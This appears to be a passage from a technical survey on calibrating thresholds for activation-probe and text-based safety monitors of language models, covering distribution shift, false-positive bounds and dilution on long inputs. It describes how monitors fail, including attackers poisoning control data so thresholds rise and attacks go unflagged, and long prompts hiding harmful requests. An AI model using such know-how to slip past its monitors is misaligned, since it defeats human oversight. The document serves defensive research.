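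The choice of classifier matters even more. Logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, trained on the same attention features, matched XGBoost on the original data with an AUROC of about 0.98. On the shifted data, they averaged 0.55 and 0.64, against 0.75 for XGBoost, so the linear classifiers' rankings failed early. The finding that thresholds fail before rankings comes from particular readouts, which did not include the usual linear probe on activations.

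The Japanese translations lower all three averages. Machine translation probably caused the reversed ranking described earlier, which was nearly complete for the linear classifiers (AUROCs between 0.01 and 0.08) and weaker for XGBoost (0.228). XGBoost's 0.75 equals its average over the five shifted rows of the table plus Japanese. If the linear averages cover the same six conditions, leaving out Japanese raises them to about 0.65 and 0.76, and XGBoost's to 0.86. The translation artifact therefore explains little of the difference between classifiers.

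A threshold can still fail with a nonlinear probe. When Shire and Kim repeated nine of their model-update tests with a small neural network as the probe, the FPR at least doubled in seven, compared with eight for the linear probe. The AUROC never changed by more than 0.008.

### Medical answers in four styles

In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) tested how changes in style affect ordinary linear probes that predict whether an answer to a medical question is correct. They paired each of 500 exam questions with a right and a wrong answer, then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite every pair as textbook prose, a patient's message, a clinical note and casual internet writing. They trained the probes on the textbook versions of 400 questions and tested them on all four versions of the other 100.

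Averaged over four language models, the AUROC was 0.775 on textbook prose, 0.728 on patient messages, 0.696 on casual writing and 0.631 on clinical notes. The next table gives the results for Llama-3-8B, one of the four. The best cutoff is the one that maximises TPR minus FPR on the test data.

| Style | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy at 0.5 | Best cutoff | Accuracy at the best cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
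| Textbook | 0.808 | 0.199 | 74.0% | 0.64 | 76.5% |
| Patient message | 0.730 | 0.265 | 64.5% | 0.97 | 67.5% |
| Clinical note | 0.681 | 0.331 | 59.5% | 1.00 | 65.0% |
| Casual | 0.699 | 0.305 | 63.0% | 0.04 | 68.0% |

Mishra and colleagues conclude that a change of style alters the score's scale but preserves the ranking. A cutoff of 0.97, tuned on patient messages, would indeed be a poor choice for casual writing. However, the accuracy figures support a weaker conclusion about the ranking. On clinical notes, accuracy at a cutoff of 0.5 is 14.5 points lower than on textbook text, and the best possible cutoff recovers only 5.5 of those points.

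The cutoff also varies for reasons other than style. For each style, the researchers chose the layer with the highest AUROC on the test data, so the cutoffs in the table can come from probes at different layers. A deployed monitor would need a single layer chosen in advance. When the researchers chose the layer using only textbook prose, the average loss of AUROC grew from 0.095 to 0.160. Many of the raw probabilities were also bunched near 0 or 1, where a small difference in ranking can move the best cutoff a long way.

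The scores were already poorly calibrated before the style changed, and the change made their calibration worse. On the original textbook prose, the ECE ranged from 0.194 to 0.268 across the four language models.

Changing the source of the questions lowered AUROC more than changing their style. On MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance questions, the average AUROC fell to 0.561. Rewriting 100 of these questions to look like the training questions, without changing the answers, left the AUROC almost unchanged at 0.559. By elimination, the researchers suspect how the exam writers constructed the wrong answers. Answer length may also have contributed. In the rewritten training material, correct answers tended to be longer, and a classifier that only counted words reached an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.77. It reached only 0.52 on the original MedMCQA answers, so a probe that had partly learned to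 use length would have lost that signal.

A change of language came closer to moving scores without changing their order. In *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing*, Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict, before a model began to answer, whether it would solve a maths problem. Probes trained on English still ranked problems usefully in nine other languages, but their probabilities became less accurate. Some of this loss may be due to differences in the models' success rates between languages. Training on the same number of examples spread over ten languages reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) by 38% to 69%, depending on the model, and also improved the ranking.

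### Probes carried over to successor models

According to the formula for rotation, a probe can still work after a large one. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tests this prediction. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models, which have learned only to predict text, and applied the probes unchanged to two successors of each model. One was a chat model tuned to follow instructions, and the other was a distilled reasoning model, made by training the base model on the outputs of the stronger DeepSeek-R1.

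The training prompts came from XSTest, a set designed so that alarming words don't predict the label. It pairs safe questions, such as how to kill a Python process, with unsafe ones that use the same words, such as how to kill a person. Tsatsos always tested a probe on types of prompt that were absent from its training data.

The direction from the average safe activation to the average unsafe one rotated by 17° to 35° between a base model and its successors. The AUROC started between 0.878 and 0.931 and changed by −0.011 to +0.027. On prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

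Part of the explanation is that the cosine of 35° is 0.82, so a rotation of that size removes less than a fifth of the separation. The successors' classes were also slightly easier to separate to begin with. In the distilled models, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the available separation, more than the 82% to 86% predicted from the angles alone. Tsatsos suggests that some of the rotation was perpendicular to the probe's weights, where it has no effect, but the evidence comes from only four models. Directions unrelated to safety, such as the one separating longer prompts from shorter ones, rotated by similar amounts. The angle is therefore a poor test of whether an old probe still works.

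Thresholds did not carry over between datasets. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest and applied it to prompts that OR-Bench labels toxic. The threshold caught 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts, because they scored lower than XSTest's unsafe prompts. He ran this test on the base models themselves, so the change of dataset was enough to cause the failure.

### Harmless prompts that sound harmful

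OR-Bench also contains 1,319 prompts that sound harmful but are labeled benign. At the default threshold of 0, where the estimated probability of harm is 50%, the four base-model probes flagged 29% to 42% of these prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of the harmful-sounding prompts, although the AUROC on OR-Bench changed by no more than 0.042. An upward offset in the scores would produce this pattern.

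Nobody had validated the threshold of 0. A higher one could flag fewer harmful-sounding prompts, but it could also miss more toxic ones. The AUROC between the two groups roughly indicates how many more. The last column below is an estimate that assumes scores are normally distributed with equal spread in both groups. For every model, the same assumption reproduces the observed share of toxic prompts flagged at a threshold of 0 to within about two percentage points.

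| Base model | AUROC, toxic against harmful-sounding | Toxic flagged at 0 | Harmful-sounding flagged at 0 | Toxic flagged if harmful-sounding falls to 5% (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.747 | 67% | 29% | 24% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.669 | 59% | 35% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.702 | 70% | 42% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.840 | 81% | 29% | 41% |

A threshold strict enough to avoid flagging the harmless prompts would miss most of the toxic ones. The high flag rate is therefore mainly a local ranking failure, in which the probes rank prompts poorly within one kind of traffic. The probes ranked toxic prompts well against ordinary instructions, with AUROCs between 0.944 and 0.998. For Llama-3.1-8B, the 0.669 in the table was barely better than the 0.640 of a classifier that used only the prompt text.

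The overall AUROC can easily hide such a failure because it averages the AUROCs against each kind of benign prompt, weighted by how common that kind is. If 5% of benign prompts sound harmful, and the AUROC is 0.669 against those and 0.98 against the rest, the overall AUROC is 0.964.

A model update can raise the false positive rate more on safe prompts that resemble harmful ones than on other benign prompts. When Shire and Kim replaced Phi-3-mini with Phi-3.5-mini, the false positive rate on general benign prompts rose by a factor of 1.17, while the share of XSTest's safe prompts that were flagged rose by a factor of 2.18. A check on ordinary benign traffic would have missed most of the increase on XSTest.

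Developers need harmful and benign prompts on the same sensitive topics to tell the two kinds of failure apart in a deployed monitor. They also need people to check the labels, because OR-Bench's labels come from automated moderation, and harmful prompts mislabelled as benign would make the ranking look worse than it is. If some threshold gives acceptable error rates on these prompts, the problem was the old threshold. If none does, developers can train a new probe on the same activations, including harmful-sounding benign prompts in the training data, and test it on unseen prompts. A clear improvement would mean that the activations contain the distinction and the old probe used the wrong direction. Otherwise, developers can try other layers or a different kind of classifier.

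## Setting a threshold on benign control data

A threshold set on benign control data, as in Shire and Kim's tests of model updates, can produce an FPR above or below the target. The size of the error depends on how many benign examples are used and how closely they resemble the monitor's real traffic.

### The quantile rule

A developer who wants an FPR of α takes these steps:

1. Collect m benign examples that played no part in training the probe.
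2. Run each one through the language model and the monitor to get its score.
3. Sort the scores from highest to lowest.
4. Count down to position α × m and use the score there as the threshold.

With 200 benign examples and a target false positive rate α of 5%, the threshold is the tenth-highest score, and ten examples reach it unless there are ties. This threshold is the 1 − α quantile of the benign scores, here the 95th percentile.

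The first step matters because training pushes down the scores of the benign training examples. New benign examples tend to score somewhat higher, so a threshold set on the training examples would be too low.

The rule doesn't need harmful examples. Harmful examples are rare, and Tsatsos's threshold test showed that they vary so much that one collection is a poor guide to another.

However, the rule does not guarantee any minimum TPR. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, a threshold set on benign prompts from the original data caught only 3% of the harmful prompts in WildJailbreak, compared with 25% for an oracle threshold. On JailbreakBench prompts, the thresholds for target FPRs of 0.1% and 1% were higher than every score, so the monitor raised no alarms.

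### Sampling error

Even when the control examples come from the right population, different samples give different thresholds. The share of m benign cases that reach a fixed threshold has a standard error of √(α(1 − α)/m), where α is the true FPR. For 200 cases and an FPR of 5%, the standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95/200) = 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points. The true FPR of a threshold set by the quantile rule varies by about the same amount. With 200 control examples and a 5% target, it lies between 2.4% and 8.4% in 95% of samples.

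For small targets, the relative error is about 1/√(αm), where αm is the number of control examples that reach the threshold. Ten such examples give an error of about 32% of the target, and 50 give about 14%. A 1% target therefore requires five times as many control examples as a 5% target for the same relative precision.

In their first set of tests, Shire and Kim used 1,000 control prompts, so about ten of them scored above a 1% threshold. So that the results didn't depend on one split, they redrew the split between control and test prompts 1,000 times and averaged the results. Before any model update, the spread across draws in the FPR's relative error was 0.36 to 0.45 times as large at a 5% target as at a 1% target. The formula gives a ratio of 1/√5, or about 0.45.

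A threshold set at the target quantile is also about as likely to have a true FPR above the target as below it. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 datasets, each with about 500 benign cases, and set a threshold for a 5% FPR on each. About half of the thresholds had a true FPR above 5%. Cross-validation, which averaged the FPR over five parts of the benign data, did no better.

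### A bound on the true false-positive rate

To make an overshoot unlikely, a developer has to set a higher threshold, and can calculate how much higher using the theory of order statistics (the values in a sorted sample). Let T be the r-th highest of m control scores, let the monitor raise an alarm when a score exceeds T, and let q be the true FPR. Assume for now that there are no ties and that control examples and new benign cases are independent draws from the same population.

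1. For each control example, consider its tail mass, the share of the whole benign population that scores higher.
2. A randomly drawn example is equally likely to fall at any percentile, so its tail mass is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.
3. The r-th highest score has the r-th smallest tail mass, and that tail mass is q.
4. The r-th smallest of m independent uniform numbers follows a Beta(r, m − r + 1) distribution, so q does too.

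The result holds for any distribution of scores. The average of q is r/(m + 1), and the chance that it exceeds the target is

Pr(q > α) = Σ C(m, j) αʲ (1 − α)ᵐ⁻ʲ, summed over j from 0 to r − 1

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j examples from m. The sum is the chance that fewer than r of the m control examples come from the top α of the benign population.

Tong and colleagues choose a tolerated chance, δ, that the FPR will exceed its target, and use the lowest threshold that keeps the chance within δ. With 200 benign examples, a 5% target and δ = 5%, this threshold is the fifth-highest score, which has a 2.6% chance of exceeding the target. The ordinary quantile rule would use the tenth-highest score, which has a 45% chance. The higher threshold yields fewer detections because its FPR averages only 2.5%.

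The strictest threshold that the control data can supply is the single highest score, where r = 1. It overshoots only if all m examples miss the top α of the population, which has probability (1 − α)ᵐ. Requiring this to be at most δ and taking logarithms gives

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

The inequality reverses because log(1 − α) is negative. The first column of numbers below gives this minimum at 95% confidence (δ = 0.05). The other two give the number of examples needed to use a lower-ranked score with the same confidence.

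| Target FPR | Highest score | Fifth-highest score | Tenth-highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 181 | 311 |
| 1% | 299 | 913 | 1,568 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 9,150 | about 15,700 |

Collecting only the minimum number of benign conversations is a poor choice, because the highest score then sets the threshold. That score may come from one odd conversation, and the FPR averages only a third of the target. With enough conversations to use the tenth-highest score, the FPR averages about 64% of the target.

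A more common guarantee covers only the average FPR. *SwarmReconGuard* (2026) describes a detector for groups of AI agents that jointly probe a computer system. Its threshold is set on m = 299 benign streams of web requests, with a target FPR of α = 1%. The threshold is the score in position ⌈(m + 1)(1 − α)⌉ from the bottom, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, which gives position 297, the third-highest score. If the whole procedure were repeated many times, the FPR would average at most 3/300, or 1%. But a developer sets the threshold only once, and a threshold at the third-highest score has a 42% chance of giving a true FPR above 1%. Using the highest score would cut that chance to just under 5%.

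### Ties and small samples

Tied scores can make the quantile rule exceed its target false positive rate even on the control data used to set the threshold. Suppose the target is 5%, and of 200 control examples, six score above 0.97 and 30 score exactly 0.97. The rule sets the threshold at the tenth-highest score, which is 0.97. A monitor that raises an alarm at 0.97 or more then flags 36 examples, or 18%.

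One easy remedy, used by Gao, is to keep the threshold but raise an alarm only for scores strictly above it, which flags six examples here. The Beta distribution then still gives a valid upper bound on the true FPR when scores are tied. Another, used by Shire and Kim, is to raise an alarm for any score that reaches the threshold, but move the threshold up one distinct control score at a time until no more than the target share of controls reaches it. Developers can also avoid many ties by thresholding the raw linear score, since a computer may round the sigmoid of a very high score to exactly 1.

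With too few control examples, the right choice is to set no threshold. One benchmark in Gao's audit supplied only 23 independent benign examples. There is a 31% chance that more than 5% of the benign population scores above all 23, and a 9% chance that more than 10% does. Even a threshold at the highest score therefore can't keep the false positive rate (FPR) within a 10% target with 95% confidence. Gao's procedure then sets the threshold to infinity, so the monitor flags nothing, and Gao reports an abstention instead of an FPR of zero.

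A developer in this position could fit a smooth curve to the scores and set the threshold from its tail, but that means assuming the curve's shape where there are no data. Gao avoids that assumption. It is safer to collect more benign examples or accept a looser target.

### Control data that differ from real traffic

*Measuring the Wrong Thing* separates two sources of error in a threshold set on benign data. With probability at least 1 − δ, the FPR on new data differs from the target by no more than about

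√(log(2/δ)/(2m)) + γ

The first term is sampling error. The second, γ, is the largest difference at any threshold between the shares of the old and new benign populations that score at or below it. For 200 examples and 95% confidence, the first term is 9.6 percentage points, which is much looser than the Beta bound because it covers every threshold at once. It falls to one point with about 18,400 examples, but adding examples from the old population does not reduce γ.

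In the paper's check on benign prompts from the original population, γ was zero. The researchers split 774 safe prompts in half, set thresholds on one half and measured the FPR on the other. The FPR was 5.7% for a 5% target and 11.1% for a 10% target, both within sampling error.

*Beyond AUROC* tests the case where γ is large. The researchers set thresholds for a 5% FPR on 200 control prompts from Dolly, a collection of tidy instructions written for training language models. They then measured the FPR on 500 benign prompts each from WildChat and ToxicChat, which both contain prompts from real chatbot users.

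They tested five detectors on each of four chat models (Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B). One was a linear probe trained on 800 benign and 800 malicious prompts. MTK compares a prompt's activations at each layer with those of 1,600 reference prompts. GradSafe compares a prompt's gradients with those of known safe and unsafe prompts. Gradients measure how small changes to the model's weights would affect its output. HiddenDetect checks the activations for signs of refusal. Windowed perplexity, which measures how unusual stretches of the text are, served as a baseline that doesn't depend on safety-related activations. The table gives the false positive rates on ToxicChat.

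| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

The FPR was also above 5% on WildChat for 19 of the 20 detector-model pairs. For the linear probe, it ranged from 15.2% to 25.6%. The exception on both datasets was HiddenDetect on Mistral, which detected only 3.7% of attacks on average at that threshold.

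The count of 19 out of 20 slightly overstates the evidence. With only 200 control prompts, chance alone could produce an FPR of up to about 9%, and three of the 19 overshoots on ToxicChat are below that. The 20 pairs also share the same control and test prompts, so they are not independent. Still, most of the overshoots are far too large to be sampling error. When the researchers set MTK's threshold on equally small samples from ToxicChat, its FPR on other ToxicChat prompts was lower than with the Dolly threshold.

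Part of the explanation is that Dolly also supplied 300 of the 800 benign prompts used to build MTK and the linear probe. The researchers removed exact overlaps, but both detectors had already learned to treat prompts from Dolly as benign. Dolly prompts scored lower than real users' prompts, which put the threshold too low. Something else must also contribute, because windowed perplexity learned nothing from Dolly and its FPR was still two to three times the target.

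An automated system labelled the WildChat prompts as benign and may have mislabelled some, so some of the apparent false alarms may have been correct. Removing prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak barely changed the FPR, but that check would miss harmful requests in ordinary language.

Setting new thresholds on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts brought MTK's FPR on other ToxicChat prompts down to between 3.2% and 5.4%. Thresholds also transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either, though still imperfectly. With the new thresholds, the linear probe's average TPR across twelve kinds of jailbreak fell from 95% to 71% on Llama-2 and from 77% to 40% on Vicuna. The higher TPRs had depended on a threshold that flagged about one in five or six harmless prompts.

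### The same failure in text-based monitors

This problem also affects monitors that don't use activations. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, Xiao (2026) tested DonkeyRail, a guardrail for email agents. The guardrail is meant to catch malicious instructions that spread by getting each agent to copy them into its replies, so it scores how closely a reply's wording matches the emails the agent has retrieved.

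Xiao set a separate threshold for each of two agent models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, using 192 legitimate replies from each. Each threshold was just above the model's fourth-highest score, so at most three replies could trigger an alert. None did for either model, which means the four highest scores were tied. Xiao then gave the agents new legitimate tasks with different request templates and email formats. The guardrail flagged 15 of Luna's 192 replies (7.8%) and 69 of Sol's (35.9%).

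Half of the tasks asked the agent to quote or reuse an email, so copying was the correct behaviour in those tasks. This mix was deliberately difficult, and the percentages would probably be lower for ordinary email. At the stricter threshold, the guardrail detected only one of the 19 replies in which Luna passed on a working malicious instruction, compared with 11 at the default threshold.

In an earlier experiment by Xiao, the test tasks used the same request templates as the control tasks. The threshold caused no false alarms on the test tasks, but it missed all 13 malicious replies. Checking a threshold on more examples of the same kind would therefore have suggested that its false positive rate was under control.

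A stricter threshold does not reliably prevent false alarms when the data shifts. *CyberCane* (2026) compares phishing filters whose thresholds were set on older email collections. Three conventional filters with a target FPR of 1% flagged 20% to 23% of legitimate messages in a 2025 collection. With thresholds that allowed no false alarms on the older mail, the filters still flagged 8.9% to 13.6% of the newer legitimate messages.

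### What the guarantees assume

The Beta bound assumes that control examples and new benign cases are independent draws from one population, an assumption that Tong and colleagues name as a limitation of their method. The guarantee on the average FPR needs only exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the control and new cases is equally likely. Gao points out that exchangeability isn't enough to bound the chance of a bad threshold.

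Independence fails when examples come in groups. Xiao's 192 control replies came from only 24 request templates, each used with eight emails. If replies to the same template tend to trigger alarms together, the effective sample size is closer to 24 than to 192, and 24 is below the minimum for either a 5% or a 10% target. Luna's 7.8% FPR would then amount to about two of the 24 templates triggering alarms, which could be chance, while Sol's 35.9% would amount to nearly nine, too many to attribute to chance.

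Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, tested monitors that look for groups of accounts working together to copy a language model's abilities. One monitor raised no false alarms in 960 samples of real WildChat traffic. If the samples were independent, this would put the FPR below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. But they came from only 24 weeks, and samples from the same week share users and topics. Treating each week as one example raises the upper bound to about 12%.

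The control examples must also match the unit on which the monitor raises alarms. If one alarm stops an agent's whole task, each control example should be a whole task rather than an individual call.

Even when all the assumptions hold, the guarantee applies to benign traffic as a whole, not to each kind of conversation within it. It also doesn't cover repeated revisions of the threshold, since each revision is another chance to exceed the target false positive rate.

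### Live traffic as control data

The obvious way to get representative control data is to sample the traffic the monitor will handle. *SpecGuard* (2026) recommends this for a detector of backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a language model misbehave. The detector's score is the rate at which a large model accepts words proposed by a smaller one. On ordinary inputs, this rate is higher for structured tasks than for open-ended summaries, so a threshold that suits one kind of task is wrong for another. Inputs with a trigger still stood out in all four kinds of text tested, so the paper recommends changing the threshold and keeping the detector.

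Data from live traffic also goes out of date. Khilar set thresholds for a 1% FPR on early weeks of WildChat, and those thresholds raised alarms in 12% of later benign weeks. Recomputing the thresholds each week from the previous eight weeks kept one detector's FPR at 0.7%, but the other detectors' FPRs ranged from 2.9% to 14.2%. Recent data helped only when the score was fairly stable from week to week.

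The main objection to live traffic is that some of it is harmful. The quantile rule then sets the share of all traffic that triggers an alarm, and harmful cases take up part of that share. The earlier example, with benign scores following N(0, 1) and harmful scores following N(3, 1), shows how much this matters when the threshold is set so that 1% of all traffic exceeds it.

| Harmful share of control data | Threshold | True FPR | TPR |
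|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.33 | 1.00% | 75% |
| 0.1% | 2.35 | 0.93% | 74% |
| 1% | 2.67 | 0.38% | 63% |
| 5% | 3.85 | less than 0.01% | 20% |

Harmful cases in the control data have a negligible effect on the threshold if they are much rarer than the target FPR. Once their share is close to the target FPR, they raise the threshold and the monitor misses more harmful cases. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) finds the same pattern in general outlier detection, where unnoticed outliers in the control data usually push the false-alarm rate below its target and reduce detection.

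Contamination can instead push the FPR above its target if the harmful cases score low. Suppose 5% of the control data are harmful and all of those cases score below the threshold. A 1% alarm rate over the whole set then means an FPR of 1.05% on the benign part. This increase hardly matters, so contamination mostly threatens detection.

A change in the harmful share of traffic causes more trouble than a constant share. Shire and Kim tested a method that measures what share of unlabelled traffic exceeds the threshold before a model update, then sets a new threshold that the same share exceeds afterwards. When 1% of the traffic was harmful both times, the FPR stayed between 0.98 and 1.09 times its target. A wave of attacks, however, can raise the new threshold, so the monitor misses more of them. When the harmful share rose from 1% to 5%, the FPR fell to between 0.12 and 0.31 times its target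 on one of their two datasets, and the TPR fell to between 21% and 23%. At a harmful share of 25%, the TPR was 5% or less.

Attackers can also do this on purpose. In Khilar's tests, every detector's detection rate fell sharply when an attack campaign grew slowly during the weeks used to set thresholds. Shire and Kim replaced only ten of 1,000 benign control prompts with the highest-scoring harmful prompts, then set a threshold for a 1% FPR. The harmful prompts had the ten highest scores in the set, so the threshold rose above every benign prompt's score. The TPR fell from 35–72% with clean control data to 0.6–1.7%. This was a worst case, since random harmful prompts would score lower, but even curated control sets are vulnerable if an attacker or a careless supplier can add to them.

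Human review can remove much of the contamination with little work, because the threshold depends only on the highest scores. For a 1% target on 10,000 live conversations, reviewers can start from the highest score and work down, discarding harmful conversations until they have found about 100 benign ones. If harm is rare, they can leave the other 9,800 or so unread. Discarding every high-scoring conversation without review would also remove the benign ones that determine the correct threshold, so the new threshold would be too low.

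## False alarms and misses on very long inputs

Control data that matches real traffic in topic and style can still give a bad threshold if its inputs differ in length from real ones. The aggregation rule determines whether the monitor then raises false alarms or misses harmful passages.

### Why a maximum rises with length

Suppose each token of a benign input has a probability p of reaching the threshold, independently of the others. An input of n tokens avoids an alarm only if every token stays below the threshold, so

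FPR = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a probe's score falsely crosses the alarm threshold once per million tokens on average, a 1,000-token input triggers a false alarm 0.1% of the time and a 900,000-token input 59% of the time, even with the same probe, threshold and kind of text. A threshold that gives a 1% FPR at 1,000 tokens would flag 99.99% of benign inputs at 900,000.

Real token scores are not independent, because high scores tend to come in runs. If the crossings came in runs of ten, a 900,000-token input would contain 0.09 runs on average, and the FPR would be about 9% instead of 59%. The formula can therefore greatly overstate the FPR, but it is right about the direction of the effect, since adding tokens never lowers the maximum score.

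Whether a higher threshold solves the problem depends on how strongly the harmful passage stands out. Suppose benign token scores follow N(0, 1), and a harmful input contains a single harmful token with score h among otherwise benign ones. Let F be the chance that every token of a benign input of the same length scores below h. The harmful input ranks higher whenever that happens. If benign tokens exceed h in both inputs, which has probability (1 − F)², either is equally likely to rank higher. So

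AUROC = F + ½(1 − F)² = ½(1 + F²)

With h = 5.5, the AUROC is still 0.983 at 900,000 tokens, and a new threshold can restore good performance. With h = 4.5, the AUROC falls from 0.997 at 1,000 tokens to 0.501 at 900,000, and no threshold can restore good performance because nearly every long benign input has some token above 4.5.

### Why a mean hides short passages

Suppose k harmful tokens have an average score of a, and the other n − k tokens have an average of b. The mean is then

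b + (k/n)(a − b)

If each token in a 100-token harmful passage scores a = 4 and every other token scores b = −1, the mean score of a 1,000-token input containing the passage is −0.5, clearly above the −1 of a benign input. In a 900,000-token input, the mean is −0.9994.

Lowering the threshold helps less on longer inputs, because the scores of harmful and benign inputs overlap more. If token scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, the mean of n tokens has a standard deviation of 1/√n, so harmful inputs score k(a − b)/√n standard deviations above benign ones of the same length. This gap is 15.8 standard deviations at 1,000 tokens but 0.53 at 900,000, where the AUROC is 0.65. Real documents also differ in their average score, and this variation doesn't shrink with length, so the actual AUROC would probably be lower.

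The shrinking spread also changes the false positive rate (FPR) of a fixed threshold on benign text. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) studies this in detectors of AI-written text. Suppose a threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above the benign mean, for a 1% FPR. At a quarter of the length, the standard deviation doubles, so the same threshold is only 1.16 standard deviations above the mean and the FPR is 12.2%. At four times the original length, the standard deviation halves and the FPR would be below two in a million, but the monitor would miss any harmful input whose score was only slightly above the benign mean.

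Real scores can depart from this theory because the mean score of benign inputs may also change with length. With thresholds set for a 5% FPR at 200 tokens, one detector flagged 29% of 10-token human-written texts, and another flagged 1%. Using a separate threshold for each length brought the average FPR to 5.0% in all 18 settings tested.

### Rules between the mean and the maximum

Most aggregation rules in use are compromises. In the table, sₜ is the score of token t.

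| Rule | Score of the whole input |
|---|---|
| Mean | (1/n) Σ sₜ |
| Attention weighting | Σ wₜsₜ, where wₜ = exp(mₜ)/Σ exp(mⱼ) |
| Exponential moving average | highest eₜ, where eₜ = γsₜ + (1 − γ)eₜ₋₁ |
| Hard maximum per head | sum over heads of each head's highest token score |
| Maximum of rolling means | highest average over any T consecutive tokens |

In attention weighting, mₜ is a learned measure of a token's relevance. McKenzie and colleagues also tested a softmax rule that computes the weights from the scores, with mₜ = sₜ/φ. This rule behaves like a maximum when φ is small and like a mean when φ is large.

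Attention weighting delays dilution without preventing it. If k harmful tokens each have a relevance m higher than the rest, they receive a share of the total weight equal to

k·eᵐ/(k·eᵐ + n − k)

With k = 100 and m = 5, the share is 94% in a 1,000-token input and 1.6% in a 900,000-token input. Raising the share to half at the longer length would require m = 9.1. Training a probe only on short inputs does little to push m that high.

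An exponential moving average gives recent tokens the most weight. With γ = 0.1, a token's contribution halves about every seven tokens, so an early passage has almost no effect on the final average. To detect such a passage, the monitor must use the highest value the average reaches. If token scores are independent, this smoothing reduces noise about as much as averaging 19 tokens.

A probe with several heads gives each token several scores. A hard maximum takes the highest score from each head, and these scores can come from unrelated parts of the input. Several stray high scores can then add up to a false alarm.

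Rolling means help because a harmful request usually spans several tokens. Averaging ten independent scores reduces the standard deviation from 1 to 0.32. Ten consecutive tokens at 4 then have a mean 12.6 standard deviations above the benign mean, while one stray token at 4 raises its window's mean by only 1.3 standard deviations. The false-alarm rate still rises with input length because there are more windows, but a developer can set a much higher threshold and still catch a ten-token request like this. In the version that Kramár and colleagues selected for Gemini, attention weights the tokens within each ten-token window, and the monitor uses the highest window score. Harmless text outside a window therefore doesn't reduce the weight on tokens inside it.

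### Million-token prompts in Gemini

To test these rules, Kramár and colleagues built their 900,000-token benign prompts by taking coding requests from their short test set, having Gemini suggest related GitHub repositories, and putting the repositories' code before or after the request. For long attacks, they placed a harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. They chose each probe's threshold on validation data and used long prompts only for evaluation. Except where noted in the table, they also trained the probes only on short prompts.

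| Probe | FPR, short | FPR, long | Misses, short | Misses, long | Lowest possible AUROC, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.01 |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.12 |
| Attention-trained, hard maximum | 1.9% | 44.0% | 8.4% | 0.0% | 0.56 |
| Hard maximum, 20 heads | 1.1% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0.0% | 0.18 |
| Linear, exponential moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 0.85 |
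| Rolling-means attention (selected) | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.96 |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.98 |

As their formulas would suggest, the mean and the attention weighting missed most long attacks, while the hard maximums flagged much of the benign long traffic. The hard maximums' perfect detection rates are therefore weak evidence that they recognize harmful requests. If 82% of harmless long prompts trigger an alarm, most attacks would trigger one even if the harmful request itself contributed nothing.

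These error rates alone don't show whether the scores had shifted or the ranking had failed. Kramár and colleagues report no AUROC for long prompts. Their appendix gives AUROCs for other tasks, such as classifying news, where training and test data came from the same distribution. Attention probes did very well on those tasks.

The error rates do set a lower limit on the area under the ROC curve, shown in the last column. The curve never falls as the FPR rises, so it stays at or above the measured TPR at every higher FPR, and the area is at least TPR × (1 − FPR). For the selected probe this is 0.970 × 0.988 = 0.96, so it certainly still ranked inputs well. For the mean and the attention probe, the limit is so low that the ranking could be anything from useless to nearly perfect.

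Kramár and colleagues also reported results for the hard-maximum probes with thresholds that put less weight on missed attacks, so the probes flagged fewer prompts. For the attention-trained probe, the FPR on long prompts fell from 44.0% to 3.8%, and the probe still missed only 2.2% of long attacks. That implies an AUROC of at least 0.94, so most of its earlier false alarms came from a bad threshold. For the 20-head probe, the FPR fell from 82.1% to 23.4% with 0.9% misses, which implies an AUROC of at least 0.76. However, the two sets of results may come from different versions of each probe, because the researchers trained 100 versions from different random starting points and picked the best on validation data.

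The stricter threshold raised the attention-trained probe's miss rate on short attacks from 8.4% to 24.1%. No single threshold could work well for both lengths, even though the probe ranked long prompts well among themselves. Computing one AUROC over short and long prompts together would mix ranking errors within each length with score shifts between lengths, because a long benign prompt can easily score higher than a short harmful one.

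There are no results at a lower threshold for the mean probe or the attention probe. The alternative thresholds raised their miss rates, to 100% and 92.2%. The dilution formula gives a reason to expect the mean probe to rank prompts poorly. The attention probe that was also trained on long prompts did well, so the activations contained the necessary information and attention weighting could use it, but the original attention probe may still have ranked the prompts incorrectly.

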